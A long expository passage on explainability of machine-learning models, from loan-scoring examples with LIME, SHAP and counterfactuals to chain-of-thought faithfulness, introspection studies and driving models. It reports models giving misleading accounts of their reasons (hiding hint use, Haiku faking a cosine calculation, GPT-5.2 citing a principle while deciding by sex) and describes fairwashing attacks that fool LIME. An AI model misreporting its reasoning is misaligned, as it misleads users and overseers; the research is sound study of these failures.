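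The narrow explanation is accurate for cases close to hers, but it leaves out the fact she would most like to know: paying off $2,000 would bring her score to 0.59 and get her the loan.

Because LIME makes its copies at random, it can also give different explanations for the same decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives LIME the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, for stability. The paper's marks are expert judgements based on earlier research, not measurements.

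LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanations showed that the program relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the collection that its accuracy figure did not reveal.

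### Shapley values: dividing up the score

A feature attribution explains a model's output by giving each input a number for its share in that output. The most widely used kind is based on Shapley values, which in game theory divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them to learned models under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

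The calculation starts from what the model predicts when it knows nothing about the applicant, which for this formula is the score of an average applicant. With an income of 35, a debt of 8 and four years at an address, that score is 0.65. Replacing the average values with hers, one at a time, gives each input's share:

| Input | Average | Applicant | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 30 | 0.01 × (30 − 35) | −0.05 |
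| Debt | 8 | 12 | −0.02 × (12 − 8) | −0.08 |
| Years at address | 4 | 1 | 0.04 × (1 − 4) | −0.12 |

The shares add up to −0.25, exactly the gap between 0.65 and 0.40. Years at address looks like the main reason for the refusal.

In a more complicated model, the change that an input causes can depend on which other inputs the analyst has already replaced. The Shapley value therefore averages over every possible order:

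φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member, and 1/3 for the set with two.

Suppose the bank instead offers a bonus of 0.12 to people who have a debt of 10 or less and have also spent at least three years at their address. The average applicant gets the bonus and our applicant doesn't. The analyst attributes the whole loss to whichever of the two features is replaced first, so averaging over both orders attributes 0.06 to each. The applicant could easily conclude that paying off her debt would get her half the bonus, but she would get none of it until she had also spent three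 years at her address.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that assign each input a share, only Shapley values have all three of the following desirable properties. The shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the proof does not determine whom to compare the applicant with. When she is compared with recent movers who average an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one year at their address, her shares are −0.10 for income, −0.04 for debt and 0 for time at her address, so the main reason is now her income.

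The method also takes a lot of computation. Three inputs have 8 possible subsets and 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Counterfactuals: searching for a different result

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the inputs would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions, because a person can use one without understanding the model.

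For the loan applicant, changing one input at a time gives three routes to approval:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income rises from 30 to 41 | 0.51 |
| Debt falls from 12 to 6 | 0.52 |
| Years at address rise from 1 to 4 | 0.52 |

There are also mixed routes, such as an income of 35 with a debt of 9. To choose among them, a program looks for an altered applicant x′ who gets the desired score y′ and is as close as possible to the real one:

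minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies between people. Without this division, the distance would depend on the units, and a change of three years would count as 3 if the bank recorded years or 36 if it recorded months.

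If income typically varies by 12, debt by 4 and years by 2, the three routes have distances of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.5, so the bank would advise the applicant to earn more. If years typically vary by 4 instead, the third distance falls to 0.75, and the bank would advise her to stay put.

The applicant could therefore receive two accurate letters, one citing her short time at the address and the other citing only her income. The Shapley values show how she differs from an average applicant, and the counterfactual shows how she could reach 0.50. Neither explanation gives the sole reason for the refusal, because the formula added all three inputs together.

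A poorly chosen distance measure can make the search produce nonsense. The 2017 paper reports a test of the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With one such measure, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. A better measure gave sensible results. For the black students in the example, it changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score, so the network was evidently using race. But the paper warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race didn't matter.

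### What a short explanation has to leave out

All of this was easy because the model had three inputs with familiar names. Charisi and colleagues were writing about systems with a million features when they claimed that every readable explanation is partly inaccurate or a lie.

Imagine that the bank switches to such a system. The average score is still 0.65 and the applicant's is still 0.40, but the five most important features account for only 0.05 of the gap, and the other 999,995 account for 0.20. The bank could write any of these sentences to her:

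- "These five features lowered your score the most." This is true, though it omits most of what happened.
- "We refused you because of these five features." This is false on any natural reading, because without them she would have scored about 0.45 and the bank would still have refused her.
- "These five features lowered your score by 0.05, and many smaller ones lowered it by another 0.20." This is true, and it also tells her how much the list omits.

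The third sentence is a counterexample to the claim, because it is short, readable and accurate. Another is a counterfactual such as "with a debt of 6, you would have been approved", which the bank can check by running the model once, however many weights it has. Charisi and colleagues are right that nobody can read a complete account of such a system, but their comparison with the child's question confuses leaving things out with saying something false. The answer "babies grow inside their mothers" leaves out nearly everything but is still true, unlike "babies come from a store".

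Rudin's remark that explanations must be wrong needs the same correction. It holds for a simple model offered as a substitute for the complex one, but a narrower statement about one decision can be entirely right.

False explanations become harder to avoid as models grow, partly because a simple model built to imitate a larger one can match its decisions while using different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a program that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in American data. A simple model that imitated it could produce the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation would often match the program's predictions but would be false about how the program computed them. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of making this mistake when it concluded from a simple model of COMPAS that COMPAS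 depended on race.

Readers also draw conclusions that aren't in the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she would get the loan if she had $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years when she has saved the money. Both assumptions would be safe with the three-input formula, but either can fail with a complicated model, and she has no way to find out whether they do.

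An accurate explanation can still make no sense if the model itself makes no sense, which can happen with quite ordinary models. Using credit records for 1,000 people, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) found an applicant whom a model refused but would have accepted if they had asked to borrow slightly more. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Both explanations accurately described the model in this case.

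According to Günther and colleagues' summary, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows mathematically that feature attributions for one decision narrow down how a model behaves only if the model is simple enough. If a model's scores can vary freely between similar applicants, an applicant's Shapley values give almost no information about what would happen if she changed anything.

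Günther and colleagues want banks to attach an "explanation card" that states how far each explanation can be trusted. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, states that an applicant should save at least 100 marks, and that this advice remains valid as long as she does not open a checking account. Such a strange condition is useful to the applicant and to anyone who wonders whether the bank should be using the model. But these conditions are much easier to work out for a small decision tree than for a network with a million features.

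### Disagreement between methods

The methods can contradict each other even on the three-input formula. Two common techniques for neural networks use the gradient, which is how much the score changes per unit of each input. One reports the gradient itself, and the other multiplies it by the applicant's own values:

| Method | Income | Debt | Years at address | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.04 | Years at address |
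| Gradient times input | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.04 | Income |
| Shapley values | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 | Years at address |

The first two rows rank the inputs in opposite order. Both rankings are correct because they are answers to different questions, but a letter that named only "the most important factor" would leave out which question was being answered.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. They ran six methods on models for predicting reoffending, judging credit risk, sorting news stories and recognising images. One of their measures compares the k most important inputs according to each of two methods:

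agreement = number of inputs on both lists / k

A stricter version of the measure also requires each input to be in the same position on both lists. For news stories, with lists of 11 words, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on it. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which had 20 inputs, than on the reoffending data, which had seven. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

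Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree in their work. In a separate survey, 86 per cent of answers about how to resolve these disagreements either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said the respondent didn't know. A bank whose staff choose explanations this way could pick the one that is hardest to challenge.

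One might hope to settle the matter by testing which explanation has the greatest faithfulness, meaning the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the tests disagree as well. Two popular ones start from a set R of inputs that an explanation picks out as important, and a score s for the model's support for its decision:

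sufficiency = s(all inputs) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(all inputs) − s(everything except R)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning that the chosen inputs are enough to produce the decision, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the decision loses its support without them. A bank might refuse anyone with a debt above 10 and anyone who has spent less than two years at their address. Our applicant fails on both counts. The explanation "Your debt is too high" passes the sufficiency test, since her debt alone would get her refused, but it fails the comprehensiveness test, since without the debt the bank would still refuse her for her short time at her address.

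Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what it is supposed to claim. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the comprehensive answer, because paying off her debt would not be enough.

### Explanations that ignore the model

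Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, have failed a much more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. This removes what the network learned, so a map that explains it should change completely.

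The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An equivalent program for explaining loan refusals would always name the input furthest from the average, so an applicant would get the same plausible reason whatever formula the bank used.

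Other maps changed in ways that people could easily miss. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised. But the positive and negative signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against "bird", no longer matched those in the original map.

Later work has been less critical of particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task had confounded the earlier results, and found that guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. It kept the principle that an explanation must depend on the model. But a method can pass and still explain little. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same. The maps show which parts of the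 image the network used, but not how it used them.

### Explanations made to look innocent

The failures described so far are accidental, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews research on deliberate ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can make LIME and SHAP hide discrimination. Aïvodji and colleagues had already coined the term "fairwashing" for showing an auditor an innocent-looking substitute model.

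LIME's weakness is that changing inputs at random produces altered copies unlike any real applicant, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years at the same address. A dishonest bank could train a program to recognise these copies and score them with the respectable three-input formula, while judging real applicants by their neighbourhood. LIME's explanation would then be based mostly on scores from the three-input formula, so it would describe that formula.

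Experts disagree about how easily SHAP can be manipulated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as open to manipulation, whereas Sovrano and colleagues rate its resistance to attack at 4 out of 5. A demonstrated attack should count for more than a rating. Even with the trick in place, the bank's real decisions still follow the neighbourhood rule, so an auditor with records of actual applicants could find the pattern in them, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with hospital records.

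### Tracing the computation inside a language model

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals treat the model as a black box. Researchers who study language models have also tried to follow the computation itself, and by 2026 the leading technique was circuit tracing, which Anthropic proposed. *WASD* (2026) and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describe how it works:

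1. Researchers train a replacement model, which approximates the original but splits its activity into a very large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. They run one prompt through it and note which features become active.
3. They compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They draw the result as a graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows.

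The contribution of a feature s to a later point t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the feature is and w its effect on t. This is the same arithmetic as in the loan formula, where an income of 30 times a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.30. The difference is that nobody has labelled the features. People have to look at what activates each one, group those that seem to belong together and name the groups.

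The method works well on short chains of facts. If a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model for the slow work of grouping and naming, and tested it on 100 prompts about capitals. For 97 prompts, it found a group that corresponded to the intermediate step. The model's answer didn't include this step, so a reader could only have guessed at it.

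The graph covers a single prompt and describes the replacement model, which is only an approximation. It also leaves out whatever seems unimportant. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) stopped adding features once they accounted for 80 per cent of the measured influence. Even with that cutoff, one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a powerful data-centre chip. The car from the previous section would have made 12,000 decisions in that time. *ADAG* (2026) lists questions that a finished graph leaves unanswered, including what role each point plays and whether the same circuit explains any other output.

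The names are another source of error. Researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the components in a replacement model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds on artificial data they had built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of its variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent.

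Researchers then applied Adebayo and colleagues' idea to real language models by fixing part of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well people's descriptions could fit their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had already found a similar result when the language model itself was random. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore have little to do with what the model learned.

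Other tests give more favourable results. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders from a trained language model clearly beat those from a random one on most measures that compare features with known concepts, such as a person's profession, so the features evidently carry some real information. But the research casts doubt on accepting a feature because its label sounds right, which is a serious problem for a method whose final step is labelling.

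Researchers can also train language models to be easier to interpret, much as Rudin recommends for models used in loan and bail decisions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined models in which most weights are zero, and tested on fresh samples of text whether short descriptions of what single weights do held up. A sizeable share did in the sparse models, but almost none did in ordinary models. Even an accurate description of one weight explains little of a decision, which may involve thousands of weights.

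## Whether a system's own account of its reasons can be believed

When end users ask a language model why it made a decision, it can answer in plain words, without weights or graphs, and in as much detail as they want. But the answer is another output of the model, and the process that produces it may not be the one that made the decision.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model reads an application and makes a decision. If the applicant asks why, it reads the application, the decision and her question, then writes an explanation. Its training text included a great deal about lending, so it can write a sensible reason for refusing someone with a debt of $12,000. It could write an equally sensible one for a refusal by another bank, whose methods it has no information about. The plausibility of an explanation is therefore no evidence that it describes what led to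 the decision. However, the model keeps intermediate results from the text it has already processed and can draw on them when it writes the explanation. The explanation may therefore contain real information about the decision, though only experiments can show how much.

Researchers have tested three kinds of account:

- Reasoning before the answer. The model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and then answers. This text can influence the decision.
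- An explanation afterwards. The model has already decided, so the text can describe the decision but cannot have influenced it.
- A report on an internal state. The model describes the activity inside its own network, such as which concept is active there.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Even when the reasoning comes first, the answer depends on both the question and the written text, so the model can bypass the text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

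| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer at once and then writes an argument for it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not reflect what it computes | Alter or remove the text, and check whether the answer gets worse |
| The choice of words carries hidden content | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether the answer gets worse |

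Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models and found that none of them reports a full set of such tests.

Some of the newest results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released that September. Astra carried out tasks, and a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. In some tests, the researchers changed the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor had to work out whether the change had influenced Astra's answer.

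Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When it wrote at length, most of the gap closed. An exception was a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers, which a patient would read, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its chain of thought was less faithful than Sol's.

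According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible. More encouragingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of hidden content in Astra's reasoning.

### The hint experiments

The usual test for planted cues works like this:

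1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the written accounts in those cases mention the hint's influence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models with planted hints. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models in such tests used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

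Some models acknowledge the cue more often than others. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary DeepSeek model without that training. Someone reading R1's reasoning to find out what had swayed it would still miss the cue's influence in about two cases out of five.

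How often a model acknowledges using a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is therefore means little, because the same model can score very high or very low depending on which hints are tested.

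Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign is a model that argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions. If it argues that river A is longer than river B when asked whether A is longer, and that B is longer when asked whether B is, something other than the rivers' lengths is determining its answers. Reasoning models did better here too, but were not entirely faithful.

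In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a chain of thought that misreported how the model reached its answer. The problem required the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The researchers told the model that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The trace showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features that represented the suggested answer, the model moved away from 0.8. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the trace showed the model computing the root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the person had suggested. A reader who saw only the two written solutions would have had little reason to trust one more than the other.

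The hint test works less well as models improve, because planted hints seldom change a capable model's answers and the third step then leaves few cases to count. An omission is also less serious than a falsehood, since the reasons the model did write down may also have influenced the answer. But omissions still matter to a regulator who wants to know whether an applicant's race affected the decision, because a forbidden reason is the kind that a model might leave out.

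### Explanations given afterwards

The same Anthropic research produced a well-known example of a false explanation after the fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the trace showed two computations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

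The likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add separately during training. The explanation would not harm a pupil, because the school method works, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know why the model sometimes gets sums wrong.

One example can't show how often this happens. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next, using 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its judgement. Another model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would judge a similar patient who differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that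 the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' explanations gave gains of 11 to 37 per cent, so even the best left nearly two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. The average gain across the models was 42.8 per cent for judgements about diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot trust such explanations in general.

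Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its choice had depended on the victims' sex, but it had given a respectable principle as its reason. This was not the general pattern, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more misleading about race, sex and age than about other features, and were most misleading about education and occupation, which matter most to the task.

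Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer:

| Models | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack. But a model that had no access to the decision, and could only offer a sensible reason for it, provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. This suggests that the explanations mostly convey how a competent judge would think about such a case, and that they are useful because the models usually think in a similar way.

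*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can also give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. An applicant who asks the bank's model twice may get two reasons for one refusal. This randomness explains only part of the shortfall that Mayne and colleagues measured. For one Qwen model, it would have limited even a perfect predictor to a gain of 77.8 per cent, but the actual gain was 35.6 per cent.

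### Reports on internal states

To test whether a model can report on its own network, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, which they can do by planting a concept in the network. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method called concept injection. The researchers find the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, add it to the network's activity during an unrelated task, and ask the model about its internal state. In some trials, the model named the concept. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it described the pattern for capital letters as "overly intense, high-volume". The original paper warns that models never encounter this situation in ordinary use, so the results may not apply there.

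For a model's report to count as introspection, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that the report be correct and that the internal state it describes cause the report within the network. A model that writes something odd, reads it back and concludes that something must be wrong doesn't meet this requirement, because any outsider could do the same. The model must also represent the state as its own, not just translate it into words. By intervening on the network, the study identified components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model places the injection.

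A model's account of itself can depend heavily on how the question is phrased. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into a model while it processed some text, removed the concept, and then asked the model whether there had been an injection. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the researchers added details about how a model might access its earlier states, the probability after a real injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information had been in the network all along, but a plain question, the kind end users ask, did not bring it out.

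Sceptics doubt that any of this counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes the finding that models explain their own internals better than other models can to the architecture, since a model already works with its own internal representations, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a negative result, in which models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The dispute over the term matters little to end users, because a translation would serve them just as well as introspection if it were accurate.

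### Training models to describe themselves

Training may make a model's explanations of itself more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of example explanations and trained models on them. The models learned to describe what their internal features represent, how parts of the network affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced the output. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. The method inherits any mistakes in the interpretability tools that supplied the examples.

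Training creates another difficulty, because it can change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this with a small model, Qwen3-8B. They recorded how it answered questions with and without a hint, and trained it to state whether removing the hint would change its answer. A second term in the training penalised changes in its behaviour:

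loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The behaviour changed a little anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, and after training it answers B both times. It was trained to explain that removing the hint changes the answer, which is no longer true. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations like this, the model described its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for judgements about who was at fault in a personal conflict, and 63 per cent for whether it would refuse a request. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

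Guo and colleagues then copied internal activity from one prompt to another and found that changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty). So the explanation seems to draw on some of the same computation as the answer, which Haiku's description of its addition did not. But the training questions always named the feature to consider, and a loan applicant who doesn't suspect that her address counted against her wouldn't know to ask about it.

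*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report habits they picked up in earlier training. It notes that models not trained to report these habits can sometimes describe them, but not reliably.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some experimental driving systems write a sentence such as "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they choose a path. Engineers call them vision-language-action models. A passenger would naturally take the sentence as the reason for the braking, but whether it can be depends on how the text connects to the controls. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared four models with different connections:

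- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its movements as one continuous sequence, so the text is part of the input to every movement.
- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write one sentence, and a separate module then generates the path using the language model's internal activity. The 1.5 version had additional training by trial and error.
- ORION passes its planner a list of numbers from inside the language model instead of the text.

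Manalu and colleagues left out another model, OmniDrive, because its planner does not use the written reasoning. That text could not be the reason for the model's steering, however sensible it sounded.

For the four others, the researchers kept the camera images the same, edited the model's own text and measured how far the planned path moved on average. Any change in wording can disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

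effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows the effects of deleting the text and of rewriting its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The last column comes from a separate check on unedited text and shows how often the path ended on the side stated in the text.

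| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of driving scenes.)

Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. The text influenced Alpamayo-1.5 the most, but rewriting the decision still moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

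AutoVLA's path went the way its text stated in about nine cases out of ten on one set of scenes and in 187 of 202 on the other, yet rewriting the text changed the path less than deleting it did. The simplest explanation is that the text and the path have a common cause, such as the driving instruction the model also receives. An instruction to turn left would produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn. If so, a passenger could use the text to predict what the car will do, but not to learn why.

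The Alpamayo models went in the direction they stated about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. For the 1.5 version, the typical end point of paths described as "left" was one centimetre from that of paths described as "right". Comparing end points may exaggerate the mismatch, since a car that nudges left around a parked truck and returns to its lane can finish on either side. Even so, a passenger could not have used the stated direction to predict where the car would end up.

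The researchers also edited the images to remove the object a model had cited as its reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which shows that the text responds to the scene. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its text from nudging right to nudging left but kept nearly the same path.

Other studies reach similar conclusions with different methods. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, the models could still plan well without the written reasoning but planned worse without the background facts they received as text. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan.

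*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, ten of them built for driving, could identify which things in a scene affected the car. At a green light, for example, the light is why the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter if they stepped out, and a van parked at the side is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were not noticeably better at planning a path for a changed scene. Good answers about a scene clearly don't guarantee a good path, though a study of so few models could have missed a modest link between the two.

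### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Written reasoning can still be useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. Mayne and colleagues found that both chains of thought and explanations written for users helped to predict behaviour.

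Length matters because a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. For a short question, the model can reach the answer within that limit and write anything around it. For a long calculation or a plan with many steps, it has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. If a model needs 40 lines to solve a problem and an error in line 12 would change its answer, then line 12 is part of what produced the answer. This argument is weaker than it used to be because the limit is rising. Davies and Bearman note that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning, and that some research designs carry out long reasoning entirely inside the network.

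End users may not see the raw chain of thought. Developers have reason to withhold it, because rivals could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore ask developers to share it only with qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. The public is more likely to get an explanation written for a general audience, and the argument from length does not hold for that kind of explanation.

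### When an end user can rely on the answer

An end user can rely on a model's explanation if someone can check it without trusting the model. If the explanation is that the decision would have been different if the applicant had owed less, the bank can test this by rerunning the model with a lower debt figure. If the explanation is a calculation, the user can check the steps, and it hardly matters whether the network added the numbers in the same way.

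When a model's explanation can't be checked, the influences it mentions are more informative than its omissions. If the explanation mentions that a patient's own view influenced the advice, the patient has a good reason to get a second opinion. Leaving that view out is very little evidence that it had no influence, as the hint experiments show. For the same reason, a bank should not offer its model's explanation as evidence that race played no part in a refusal.

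A passenger can't rerun the last ten seconds of a journey, so she has to rely on tests that others have run on the same system. A follow-through rate like AutoVLA's would justify treating "turning left" as a forecast. To believe "because of the pedestrian", she would need evidence beyond the explanation itself that the car behaves differently when the pedestrian is not there.

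## Why well-meaning developers struggle to explain learned systems to non-experts

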